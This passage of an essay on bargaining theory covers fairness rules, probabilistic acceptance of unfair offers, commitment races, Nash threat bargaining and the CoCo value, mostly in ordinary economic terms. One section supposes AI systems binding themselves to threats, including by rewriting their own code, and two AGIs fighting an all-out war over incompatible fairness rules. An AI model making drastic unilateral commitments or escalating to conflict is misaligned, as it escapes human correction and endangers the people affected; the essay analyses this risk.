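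Yudkowsky worried about the mix of people a bargainer might meet. Suppose most people think (12, 12) is fair, but a few pushovers will accept 9 and let the other side have 14. Under Armstrong's solution, someone who claims 14 still gets 12 from ordinary people and gets 14 from pushovers, so everyone has a reason to claim 14. When two people who claim 14 meet, each assigns the other 9, and they end up barely better off than with no deal. A steep enough penalty prevents this because people who claim 14 then lose more with ordinary people than they gain from pushovers.

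The penalty is a waste when both sides are honest. Another commenter replaced the lists with a continuous function and found that when both players use such functions, they do best with the smallest possible penalties, which brings them very close to Armstrong's solution. The right size for the penalty therefore depends on how many pirates and pushovers there are.

### Fair sets

In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) formalised Yudkowsky's idea with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Each player chooses among a finite number of actions and may randomise between them. An outcome is a list of these choices, one for each player. A player's fair set contains every outcome in which it doesn't feel exploited, even if it exploits others. The bargaining procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in everyone's fair set.

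The main result in *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* is that such an outcome always exists if the fair sets meet certain conditions. Whatever the others do, each player must have at least one acceptable response, meaning one that leaves it feeling unexploited. Any mixture of two acceptable responses must also be acceptable, and a player's acceptable responses can't change too abruptly as the others' behavior changes.

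The proof combines the players' acceptable responses into a single map from each outcome to a set of outcomes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one outcome belongs to the set it maps to. In that outcome every player is responding acceptably, so it lies in every fair set. The outcomes with this property form a closed and bounded set, so the first player's payoff has a maximum on it. From the outcomes that reach this maximum, the proof selects those that are best for the second player, then the third, and so on. The outcomes that remain are Pareto optimal within the overlap of the fair sets.

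For example, suppose two players cooperate with probabilities p and q. *Cooperative Oracles* gives their payoffs as 2q − p and 2p − q, so cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If each feels exploited only when the other gets more, the first player accepts outcomes with p ≤ q and the second accepts those with q ≤ p. Both therefore accept only outcomes with p = q, and the best of these is for both always to cooperate, which gives each a payoff of 1.

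Now suppose each player thinks that it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, for a split of 1.1 to 0.8 in its own favour. Each also insists that for every unit it falls short of 1.1, the other must fall 0.1 short of 0.8. If both end up with u, then

u = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − u),

which gives u ≈ 0.77. Armstrong's solution would give them 0.8 each, so the penalty costs each of them only about 0.03. Most of what they lose compared with full cooperation comes from their incompatible views of fairness.

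The procedure doesn't always determine the division. If one player always cooperates and thinks that is fair, and the other objects only to getting less than its partner, every outcome in the overlap is Pareto optimal. Adding a powerless bystander whose payoff is minus the sum of the players' payoffs causes a worse problem. Any improvement for the players as a group then hurts the bystander, so every outcome is Pareto optimal, including permanent defection by both players. Garrabrant and his colleagues tried to fix this in a later post. Garrabrant then stopped the series so that a co-author could write a formal paper, but a reader who looked for the paper years later couldn't find it.

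The existence proof also takes the fair sets as given. A greedy player whose fair set meets the conditions gets a deal just as an honest player does, so whether a player gains by being greedy is a separate question.

### The acceptance probability

If you face a take-it-or-leave-it offer, there is no intermediate deal to accept, but you can get an intermediate outcome on average by accepting at random. A commenter on the 2013 post suggested accepting (11, 13) with a probability of 80%. The other player then gets an average of 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as if it had agreed to (12, 12), and you get 10.4. It therefore loses nothing by asking for 13, so the probability should be slightly below 80%.

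Yudkowsky later used this version in a novel, in a scene that *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes. In it, older children teach younger ones how to respond to an unfair split and stress that rejecting it isn't retaliation, since the other child may have made an honest mistake.

The same reasoning works for any demand. Let F be the other side's payoff from the fair deal, G its payoff if you give in, and B its payoff if you refuse. If you give in with probability p, it does worse than it would by being fair when

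p × G + (1 − p) × B < F,

that is, when p < (F − B)/(G − B).

| | F | G | B | Give in with a probability just below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer keeps $6 of $10 | $5 | $6 | $0 | 5/6, or 83% |
| Chicken | 2 | 5 | −100 | 102/105, or 97% |
| Alice's button | $10,000 | $11,000 | $9,500 | 1/3, or 33% |

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −100. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2 and counts as fair in this example. If the other driver has committed himself to going straight, you swerve about 97% of the time. Your average payoff is then about −4, compared with −100 if you never swerve, and the other driver averages less than the 2 he would have got by agreeing to the coin toss.

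The button gives a much lower probability of accepting because punishing Bob costs Alice little compared with what she demands. Bob has to refuse about two-thirds of the time, the same rate at which a campaign of threats breaks even. If she threatens him anyway, he loses $1,000 a third of the time and $10,000 the rest of the time. His average loss is $7,000, compared with $10,000 if he always refused. If pressing the button cost Alice nothing, the formula would give a probability of zero, and Bob would always refuse.

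Bob's $3,000 saving also leaves him less protected. Alice loses $500 each time she threatens someone who always refuses, but almost nothing on average when she threatens someone who follows the rule exactly, so a little spite or overconfidence would be enough for her to go ahead. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that publishing odds gives an optimistic opponent an excuse to make a low offer and hope for a lucky roll.

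The case for the rule is stronger in ordinary bargaining. A responder who accepts an offer of $4 with 83% probability makes about $3.30 on average from a proposer who honestly thinks $4 is fair, whereas she would get nothing by insisting on $5.

### How people respond to low offers

Yudkowsky wrote one version of the rule as a formula for the $10 ultimatum game. If q is an offer below $5, the responder accepts it with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01. The exponent makes the proposer's average payoff fall slightly with each cut in the offer. Here is how that compares with acceptance rates from an experiment he cites:

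| Offer | Rule accepts | Proposer's average under the rule | People accept | Proposer's average with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

An even split earned the proposer the most, but a $4 offer came close. People rejected offers below $4 much more often than the rule requires. Yudkowsky observes that they seemed to give the proposer about as much, on average, as he had tried to give them. These are group rates, so they don't show that anyone was randomising, since some people may always take $3 and others never. The difference doesn't matter to a proposer who can't tell which kind of person he is facing.

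People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted more often, including about 92% of the time at $4. (Yudkowsky read these figures from a graph, so they are approximate.) A proposer earned about $5.52 on average by offering them $4 and $4.95 by offering $5, so these responders were exploitable by the rule's standard.

Rejecting unfair offers more often than the formula says may make sense if some responders are pushovers. Suppose a proposer keeps $7 when a responder accepts $3. Most responders accept that offer 70% of the time, which gives him $4.90 on average, but a few pushovers accept it 90% of the time, which gives him $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a pushover, he does better on average by offering $3 than $5. The other responders can prevent this only by rejecting $3 more often.

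People also consider what else the proposer could have offered. In an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher that Yudkowsky cites, responders were far more willing to accept $2 when they knew that the proposer couldn't offer more. Someone who only disliked unequal outcomes would reject $2 equally often in both cases. Under the rule, a responder should also accept $2 when the proposer can't offer more, because rejecting it can't encourage a better offer.

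Standards of fairness also differ between groups. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares Kenyan farmers with another group of players. Nobody in either group accepted an offer of zero, but the farmers were especially unwilling to accept low offers and rejected almost half of those that gave them 30%. A proposer who learned what one group considers fair could easily insult someone in the other.

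It's less clear that people reject low offers out of a general commitment to fairness. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* reports a series of experiments that found no correlation between participants' rejection of unfair offers and how well they treated others in games measuring generosity, trust and cooperation. But a proposer who expects a low offer to be rejected has the same reason to offer more, whether the responder would be acting on principle or out of pride.

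The sums in Yudkowsky's table are small. Someone who turns down $2 to make a point loses little, so we can't infer that they would also turn down $20,000 out of $100,000.

### What the rule depends on

To calculate the probability, Bob has to know Alice's payoffs. Suppose he thinks pressing the button costs her $500, but it really costs her $100. He pays a third of the time, and she makes an average profit of about $267 per threat. If he knows only that the cost is between $100 and $500, he has to assume $100, and can pay at most about 9% of the time. If he has no idea what it costs her, he is safer always refusing.

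B, the proposer's payoff after a refusal, is hard to estimate when he can make a second offer. Suppose he opens by offering $1 of $10, and the responder accepts with probability 5/9. If she refuses, he offers $5 and she takes it. He averages about $7.20, because a refusal leaves him with $5 instead of nothing. With B set to $5, the formula gives a zero probability of accepting the opening offer. She should keep rejecting unfair offers until he makes his last one and only then randomise. But he can claim that any offer is his last. He may also come back with a better offer for an honest reason, such as another buyer dropping out, and she can't easily tell this from a bluff.

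Like flat refusal, the rule is pointless against something that would behave the same whatever the responder did, such as a field that yields an unfair amount of grain. But if somebody built a robot to extract $9 by refusing anything less, Yudkowsky would give in to it at most 55% of the time, since otherwise people would have a reason to build such robots or turn themselves into them. However, a bargainer who knows that people accept unfair terms from nature has a reason to look as inflexible as a field, or to send a subordinate with no authority to negotiate.

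Alice also has to believe that Bob will follow the roll. If he rolls in private and is supposed to refuse, he can save $9,000 by paying anyway and lying about the result. Alice would find this hard to detect, because a single payment is consistent with a policy of paying a third of the time, though it would disprove a claim never to pay.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use published odds at work. Before a performance review, its author, who ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, told their boss how likely they were to stay: 100% with the top rating, 90% with an average one, 70% with a below-average one, and 50% on a performance improvement plan. The author got an average rating and rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, which meant staying. The boss didn't see the roll. The author had offered to commit to a random number in advance in a form the boss could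 check later, but the company didn't think it was necessary.

Nothing in the story shows that the odds changed the rating. The odds also weren't based on the company's payoffs. If replacing the author would cost $50,000, a 10% risk of resignation costs the company $5,000 on average, so it deters an unfairly low rating only if that rating saves less than that. One commenter warned that in a workplace less used to quantifying risk, the same announcement could permanently damage trust.

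Finally, the other side must not be able to move the fair point. If Alice convinces Bob that she deserves $500 of his money, F rises to $10,500, and the probability that he pays her $1,000 doubles to two-thirds. Bob would make a similar mistake if he lowered his idea of a fair share each time a deal fell through, because people could then get better terms from him by rejecting fair deals. But if he never revises it, he will keep losing deals with honest people who know something he doesn't.

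Yudkowsky hoped that bargainers would converge on a common standard, since nobody gains by claiming more than others think is fair. He presented this as an informal suggestion and said that nobody had derived it from basic principles of decision theory. His proposal assumes that the other side adjusts its demand to Bob's policy. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that, even under his proposal, each side has an incentive to fix its demand before learning the other's. If Alice has already bound herself when Bob publishes his odds, they can't influence her demand.

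## When both sides commit first

If Bob had published his odds a week earlier, they might have influenced Alice's demand, but then she could have bound herself a week before that. Both can foresee this, so each has a reason to commit as soon as possible, perhaps before working out what would be wise to commit to. Daniel Kokotajlo described this in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019).

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents who look only at the expected consequences of their choices and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat unless doing so would invite too many more. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other. Reputation usually prevents this in ordinary life, since even a coward won't hand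 over his lunch money if he expects much more bullying as a result. Kokotajlo worries about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation matters too little, for this deterrent to work.

A side can win this race even if it commits later. If Bob predicts on Sunday what Alice will commit to on Monday and adjusts his plans accordingly, she has in effect moved first. He can therefore lose by thinking too carefully about her. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players both gain by continuing but each wants to stop just before the other does. Similarly, both sides would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each is tempted to commit while it still knows too little.

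### Policies about policies

A refusal policy doesn't end the race, because Alice can respond to Bob's policies as well as to his payments:

1. Alice can press the button or leave it alone. These are actions.
2. She commits to pressing it if Bob doesn't pay. This is a policy for responding to his actions.
3. Bob commits to refusing anyone with such a policy. This is a policy for responding to policies, and if Alice expects it, she does better to drop the threat.
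4. Alice commits to threatening and punishing Bob even if he has a refusal policy. If Bob expects this, he does better to drop the policy.

Bob can then commit to refusing people who ignore refusal policies, and so on without end. Each commitment works only if the other side adjusts to it.

Derek Parfit told a story in 1984 that has the same structure. You share a desert island with a man who always carries out his threats, and he makes you his slave by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. You escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats. He can see that you have changed and doesn't want to die, so he stops threatening you. Parfit remarks that the man was foolish not to have announced in advance that he would ignore any such change in you. One day the man forgets that you have changed and makes his usual threat to get a coconut. You refuse, and he blows you both up. Parfit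 thought it had been rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore this threat, much as MacAskill separates dispositions from acts.

### Two refusers in Chicken

Suppose the two drivers in Chicken, Carol and Dave, both say they never give in to threats. Dave announces that he is going straight. Carol hears a threat to crash into her unless she swerves, so she announces that she is going straight too. Dave hears the same threat from her, and they both stick to their policies and crash.

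Carol and Dave each call the other's refusal to swerve a threat. Under the motive test both are right, because neither would drive into an oncoming car except to make it swerve. A baseline doesn't settle the matter unless they already agree on who normally gives way. Carol is in a worse position than Bob, who can refuse Alice just by keeping his money. She can refuse Dave only by not swerving, which is exactly what he calls a threat.

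This can happen even if neither driver is stupid. With the earlier payoffs (5 for going straight while the other swerves, −100 for a crash), going straight is the better choice if the other driver is more than about 95% likely to swerve. If Carol and Dave are each 97% sure that the other will swerve, each expects an average of 1.85 from going straight and −0.03 from swerving, so both go straight and crash because each was wrong about the other.

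Two sides may clash even if both agree to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences (AI systems about as versatile as people) that each commit to punishing bullies heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's solution allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. They meet many years later and fight an all-out war.

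The two rules can easily produce incompatible demands. Suppose the systems are dividing $10, but the one that follows Nash can use at most $6. Nash's rule still gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the system that follows Nash $3.75 and the other $6.25, because each amount is 62.5% of that side's maximum. If each system insists on its own rule, they demand $5 and $6.25, a total of $11.25.

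### A race for eight dollars

Economists have studied when bargainers would choose to take this kind of risk. Suppose two people are splitting $10, and each may try to bind herself to demanding $8. An attempt succeeds half the time, and neither knows whether the other is trying. If both succeed, they get nothing. If one succeeds, she gets $8 and the other takes the remaining $2. If neither succeeds, they split the money evenly. Here is what you would get on average:

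| | The other side tries | The other side doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| You try | $3.75 | $6.50 |
| You don't try | $3.50 | $5.00 |

For example, if both sides try to commit, you are equally likely to get $0, $8, $2 or $5, which averages $3.75. Trying is better for you whatever the other side does. But if both sides try, talks break down a quarter of the time and each side averages $1.25 less than if neither had tried.

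They also have no reason to stop at $8. If the other side is trying for $8, you would average $4.25 by trying for the whole $10 (assuming that someone who hasn't bound herself will accept next to nothing). Once both are trying for everything, the risk of a clash no longer discourages either side, because giving in would bring nothing.

In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published a more general model in which each side can attempt a binding commitment at a small cost. They repeatedly ruled out any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does. If attempts succeed with probability q, and q is less than 1, only one outcome survives, in which talks break down with probability q². If attempts always succeed, three outcomes survive. One side takes everything in two of them, and the third has a high risk of conflict. According to *Commitment in Alternating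 Offers Bargaining*, their result shows that incompatible commitments may be unavoidable when people can attempt them only before the talks and can't be certain of success.

A less reliable way of committing can therefore make a clash harder to avoid. Vincent Crawford had found something similar in 1982. In his model, two bargainers make demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each learns privately what it would cost her to back down, and then decides whether to do so. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, explains that when a high cost is unlikely, every equilibrium of Crawford's model carries some risk of disagreement. (In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.)

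The $8 example has the same feature. If attempts to commit succeed less than 60% of the time, each side does better by trying, whatever the other does, because the other side's attempt will often fail. Above 60%, a side that expects the other to try does better by holding back, so there is an equilibrium in which one side tries, the other yields, and talks never break down.

Secrecy about the cost of backing down matters in Crawford's model. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, report that when everyone knows these costs and there is no randomness, models usually predict an efficient deal. Commitments then change how the money is divided without wasting any of it.

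### Waiting for the other side to give in

So far, a clash has meant that both sides get nothing. In many real disputes they can keep talking, so incompatible demands delay agreement instead. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, studied bargaining in which some people are obstinate, meaning they never change their demand. Ordinary bargainers can gain by pretending to be obstinate too. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, says the result looks like a war of attrition.

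Suppose two equally impatient people both hold out for $8 of the $10, and each day of delay makes an agreement worth 3% less to them. Giving in today brings $2. Waiting a day costs 6 cents of that, but brings an extra $6 if the other side gives in. So waiting is worthwhile if the other side has more than a 1% chance of giving in that day. In equilibrium, each ordinary bargainer gives in at about this rate, and if truly obstinate people are very rare, the standoff lasts about 50 days on average. After counting the cost of delay, each side does no better on average than if it had taken $2 on the first day, so together they waste $6 of the $10.

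Asking for less can shorten the wait. If one side demands $5 instead of $8, an opponent holding out for $8 could take $5 today rather than $2, so she loses more by each day's delay and has less to gain by winning. Abreu and Gul found that the delay disappears as obstinate people become very rare. If there are enough different kinds of obstinate people to imitate, the final shares depend on patience. A bargainer who is twice as impatient as the other gets half as much, about $3.33 to $6.67. Once both sides have taken up their positions, the order and timing of offers don't matter, provided that both can make them often, so being slightly quicker to speak during the talks is no great advantage in this model.

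Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, also found a war of attrition when commitments wear off at random times. Both sides start with incompatible demands and reach agreement when one commitment wears off. The terms are more equal when commitments wear off faster.

Laboratory evidence supports some of this theory. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer built obstinate types into a bargaining game, and their subjects imitated those types, as Abreu and Gul predicted.

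But people don't always commit as aggressively as they could. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people divide €12 in an ultimatum game where a failed deal left the proposer with €2 and the responder with nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself to a minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. Most responders demanded about half or a little more, although a selfish responder should demand €10 and leave the proposer with the €2 he would get anyway. When both players could commit at the same time, they tended to choose an even split. By the late rounds, almost no money was wasted in either version, while failed deals remained common in the ordinary ultimatum game.

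That is encouraging, but commitments in this experiment always succeeded, so it lacked the uncertainty that makes clashes unavoidable in the 2008 model. The players were also dividing a sum with an obvious midpoint. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues that gives less reason for optimism. Responders committed the same way whether or not they learned of the proposer's commitment first, so the risk of a clash didn't make them more careful.

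### Who is watching

Someone who loses money by keeping a commitment may make it back from people who hear about it. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong argued that this helps extorters more than it helps people who threaten to wreck a shared deal (brinkmanship). Suppose Alice knows that Bob will never pay. Pressing the button costs her $500, but she profits if it persuades even one more victim to pay $1,000. Similarly, a blackmailer with compromising photographs of several people can publish one person's to frighten the rest.

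A seller who has sworn to accept no less than $12 and refuses $9 also proves that he keeps his word. But people who hear about it can buy from someone else, whereas Alice's victims have to deal with her. A reputation for carrying out brinkmanship threats can therefore drive away the buyers the seller hopes to profit from.

Armstrong's distinction becomes less clear when one side has nowhere else to go. In his example, Walmart pays $1 to check each supplier and knows that none will charge less than $10. It refuses an offer of $10.50 from a supplier it has already checked, and publicises the refusal. Checking and buying from another supplier will cost at least $11, so Walmart loses at least 50 cents to frighten other suppliers into charging less. Armstrong counted this as extortion. A small supplier whose only possible customer is Walmart can't respond to its reputation by staying away.

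Audiences can also make a clash worse. If Alice has many other victims to impress, and Bob has many other extorters to discourage, both may do better by holding firm and fighting than by backing down, even when each knows that the other will hold firm too.

### Can capable agents ignore the race?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. He would apply his acceptance rule to an unfair demand whether it came before or after his own commitment, so a person who knows this gains nothing by committing early. He also sees no need to threaten the other side in return, so a disagreement about fairness doesn't have to become a war.

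Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle such cases well, but he was less sure that people would build such agents. People might deliberately design an AI system to make the best response to whatever it faces, as standard game theory recommends, or a system might pick up this habit early and bind itself before it knew better. An AI system could also make drastic commitments more easily than a person can, by changing its own code. Kokotajlo mentioned a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who luckily had no way to bind herself to do it.

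Anthony DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes a stronger objection, which applies even to highly capable agents. He calls approaches like Yudkowsky's "Fair Policy". He argues that even if everyone who wants to be fair has the same division in mind, this policy solves the problem only if nearly everyone else adopts it too, or if the other side chooses its demand in response to yours.

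He sees no good reason to expect the other side to respond. Bob doesn't let Alice's commitments determine his policy, because then she could exploit him. For the same reason, Alice can refuse to let Bob's policy determine her demand. She might even reward him for adopting her idea of fairness and punish him for keeping his own. Each would then be trying to train the other.

DiGiovanni also doesn't expect all capable agents to converge on one way of bargaining. They would probably converge on the best way to solve a problem that involves no other agents, but the best way to bargain depends on who else is bargaining. A system that has dealt mostly with agents that give in has reason to demand more than one that has dealt mostly with agents that refuse. Two systems could also follow the same decision theory and still disagree about the evidence or about how to describe the problem. FDT agents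 can cooperate with their twins, but what makes that possible helps them little with a stranger who reasons differently.

This is why he separates bargaining from problems like the prisoner's dilemma. There, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so each can commit to cooperating if the other does. Carol and Dave also agree that crashing is terrible, but each wants the other to swerve. Greater ability might help them carry out an agreement without helping them choose one.

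DiGiovanni argues that updateless agents face the same problem. Such an agent doesn't have to commit early, because it can later do whatever a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. This could keep it from making a foolish commitment just because it hadn't thought of some other fair division. But if Carol and Dave both refuse to let what they learn about each other's demands weaken their positions, they are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each goes straight if they think the other is likely enough to swerve, and their initial beliefs may not match.

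He also identifies a problem with Yudkowsky's earlier proposal to work down a list of increasingly poor deals until both sides find one they can accept. Suppose Friendly, an AI with good aims, is bargaining with Clippy, which has bad ones, and Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down rather than fight. If they adopt the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear an all-out fight and may demand more, so Clippy refuses to take part. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have without the procedure, but Clippy would have trouble checking what that demand would have been.

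Another possible answer is to avoid looking at the other side's commitments. If Dave drives blindfolded, Carol gains nothing by throwing her steering wheel out of the window, because he can't see her do it. If both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. But each still has to decide whether to swerve based only on what they believed beforehand, so the blindfold works like another commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally claimed that an agent could escape the race by not simulating its opponent until after committing. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution could stop slightly incompatible demands from leading to disaster.

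Aggressive commitments are still a bad bet in general. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because a wider range of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones. If a bargainer can get $5 of $10 from anyone by asking for an even split, committing to demand $8 pays off only if more than five in eight of the people he meets give in. He would have to be quite confident that enough of them will, or care very little about what happens when talks fail. DiGiovanni argues that some capable agents could have such beliefs or values, and that they may avoid learning that they are wrong for fear of losing bargaining power.

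I find DiGiovanni more convincing on whether a fixed rule solves the problem, though Yudkowsky's rule still removes one reason to race.

 

If the other person bound herself before she learned of the rule, the damage depends on how bad a failed deal is. When two people are splitting $10, a few failed deals are tolerable, but in Chicken a player following the rule still has a roughly 3% chance of refusing to swerve, which risks a fatal crash. Averaging over a random order of turns, as the ROSE value does, would remove the advantage of moving first, but both sides have to accept that rule before they bind themselves to anything else.

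## Bargaining solutions that pay the side with the stronger threat

Alice and Bob would have no reason to race if they had already agreed on a rule for turning their possible threats into a settlement. Nash's 1953 theory supplies such a rule. Both sides bind themselves to threats, but they choose them at the same time and know how the bargaining will end, so neither has to carry out its threat. The side with the more damaging threat gets the better deal.

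### From threats to a settlement

In his 1950 solution, Nash took the disagreement point as given. Three years later, Nash let the two sides choose it. The theory has three steps:

1. Each side commits itself to a threat, meaning whatever it will do if the talks fail. It may pick a harmless action, or choose at random among several.
2. The two threats together determine what each side would get without a deal. This is the disagreement point.
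3. The two sides then do whatever is best for them jointly, and share the gain over the disagreement point by Nash's earlier rule.

Both sides know in step 1 what will happen in step 3, so each picks the threat that will improve its share, whether or not it would want to carry it out.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, explain how much simpler this becomes with transferable utility. Let s be the largest total the two sides can reach together, and d₁ and d₂ their payoffs at the disagreement point. A deal gains them s − d₁ − d₂, and each gets half of that, so side 1 ends up with

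d₁ + ½(s − d₁ − d₂) = ½s + ½(d₁ − d₂),

and side 2 with ½s − ½(d₁ − d₂). The threats matter only through the difference d₁ − d₂. Side 1 wants that difference to be as large as possible and side 2 wants it as small as possible, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game, in which one side wins exactly what the other loses. John von Neumann had proved that such a game has a definite value. Call it δ. Side 1 can guarantee a difference of at least δ, and side 2 can prevent it from being any larger. The settlement is therefore

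½s + ½δ for side 1 and ½s − ½δ for side 2.

In the button case, the difference between Alice's and Bob's payoffs is zero if Alice leaves the button alone and $9,500 if she presses it, which leaves her with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. Bob has no threat of his own, so the contest is worth $9,500 to Alice. The most they can have together is $20,000. Alice gets half of that plus half the contest's value, $10,000 + $4,750 = $14,750, and Bob gets the remaining $5,250. Alice therefore gains $4,750 from having the button, without pressing it.

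That is much more than the $1,000 she originally asked for. If she could make a final demand that Bob fully believed, she could ask for almost all his savings. Nash assumes the bargainers are equally skilled, so they instead split equally the $10,500 that they save together if Alice doesn't press the button. If Bob also has a button, which costs Alice $2,000 and him another $1,000, then pressing both would cost him only $8,500 more than it costs her, and his payment drops to half of that, $4,250.

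In the sale, neither side can hurt the other except by refusing to trade, so the theory gives the same prices as the 1950 version: $9, or $7.50 if the buyer could gain $3 at another shop. It still rewards legitimate bargaining power, but unfortunately it rewards threats at the same rate. The buyer would get the same $1.50 off if she had no other shop but could do $3 of damage to the seller at no cost to herself.

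### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, reach the same settlement by splitting a game into two simpler ones. If an outcome pays the players a and b, then

(a, b) = (½(a + b), ½(a + b)) + (½(a − b), ½(b − a)).

The first pair of numbers gives the payoffs in a team game, in which both players always get the same amount. The second gives the payoffs in a contest, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player's cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, is the highest payoff in the team game plus the value of the contest to that player.

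Their example has two hot-dog vendors, who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Their daily profits in dollars, with vendor 1's first, are:

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
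| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and make $400 between them. If vendor 2 went to the airport instead, they would make $680, or $340 each if split equally. In the contest, both do best by going to the beach, where vendor 1 is $200 ahead. Vendor 1 therefore gets $100 more than an equal share and vendor 2 gets $100 less, so their CoCo values are $440 and $240. To reach these amounts, vendor 1 takes the beach and pays vendor 2 $160 a day to go to the airport.

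The result seems reasonable here, largely because the vendors would do what they threaten anyway. Without a deal, vendor 2 would go to the beach because she makes more money there. Alice would not press her button for its own sake, but the formula treats her threat the same way.

Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten separately worked out bargaining rules that all give this answer when side payments are possible. Without side payments, the rules can disagree. Under Nash's rule, the vendors would toss a coin each day for the beach, and they would make $420 and $140 on average. Kalai and Kalai also assume that agreements are binding and that players care only about their average winnings.

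The two sides may not know who would win the contest. A longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), gives the example of two professional wrestlers. The winner of their match gets $1,000, but they share an extra $500 if they put on a choreographed show instead of really fighting. Each may think he is the better fighter. They can settle this in a private bout, then stage the show and split the $1,500, with $1,250 going to the winner of the bout and $250 to the loser. Each man's average payoff then equals his CoCo value, whatever his chances of winning. A trial like this is only useful when it does little damage, so Alice couldn't use one to show Bob what her button does.

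### A reward for worse weapons

When only one side can do harm, the payment is half of the harm minus half of what the harm would cost the threatener:

| Harm to Bob | Cost to Alice | Value of the contest | Bob pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $500 |
| $10,000 | $500 | $9,500 | $4,750 |
| $50,000 | $500 | $49,500 | $24,750 |
| $10,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 or more | $0 | $0 |

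Diffractor objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that a group using this rule would give all its members a reason to invent nastier ways to hurt each other, because just being able to inflict the harm would get them a better deal.

Suppose Bob also owns a $40,000 car, and Alice can improve her button so that it destroys the car too. Bob's payment would then rise from $4,750 to $24,750. Alice could spend $8,000 on the improvement and still come out $12,000 ahead, though the two of them together would be $8,000 poorer. Bob would pay up to $20,000 for a garage that protected the car from her button. The two can therefore waste a lot of money preparing for the settlement, even though the settlement itself wastes nothing.

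The last row of the table is reassuring because it shows that a threat earns nothing if carrying it out would hurt the threatener at least as much as the victim. On this point the CoCo value matches Luce and Raiffa's view rather than Schelling's. Someone who threatens to ram his new car into another person's old one gets no payment, however firmly he has committed to doing it.

### More options never hurt

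Kalai and Kalai show that the CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the players get the largest total available.
- **Payoff dominance:** if one player gets more than the other in every possible outcome, that player also does at least as well in the settlement.
- **Shift invariance:** if a player receives an extra $100 in every outcome, their settlement rises by $100 and the other player's stays the same.
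- **Redundant strategies:** adding an option that only mixes existing ones changes nothing.
- **Monotonicity:** giving a player another option never lowers that player's settlement.

They all look harmless, yet together they force Bob to pay $4,750. A version of the proof for the button case shows why:

1. Suppose Alice has no choice, because a machine is going to press the button for her. Bob has a lever that stops the machine and leaves her with $14,750 and him with $5,250. She is $9,500 ahead of him whether or not he pulls it. By payoff dominance and shift invariance, she must be at least $9,500 ahead in the settlement. The largest total is $20,000, so she gets at least $14,750.
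2. Now let Alice switch off the machine if she wants to. By monotonicity, she still gets at least $14,750.
3. Take away Bob's lever. By monotonicity, losing it can't make him better off. The largest total is still $20,000, so Alice still gets at least $14,750.

A similar argument from Bob's side guarantees him at least $5,250, which leaves no other possible division.

Diffractor rejects step 2. Bob might well pay to stop a machine that nobody controls, but it doesn't follow that he should pay as much to someone who could choose not to press the button.

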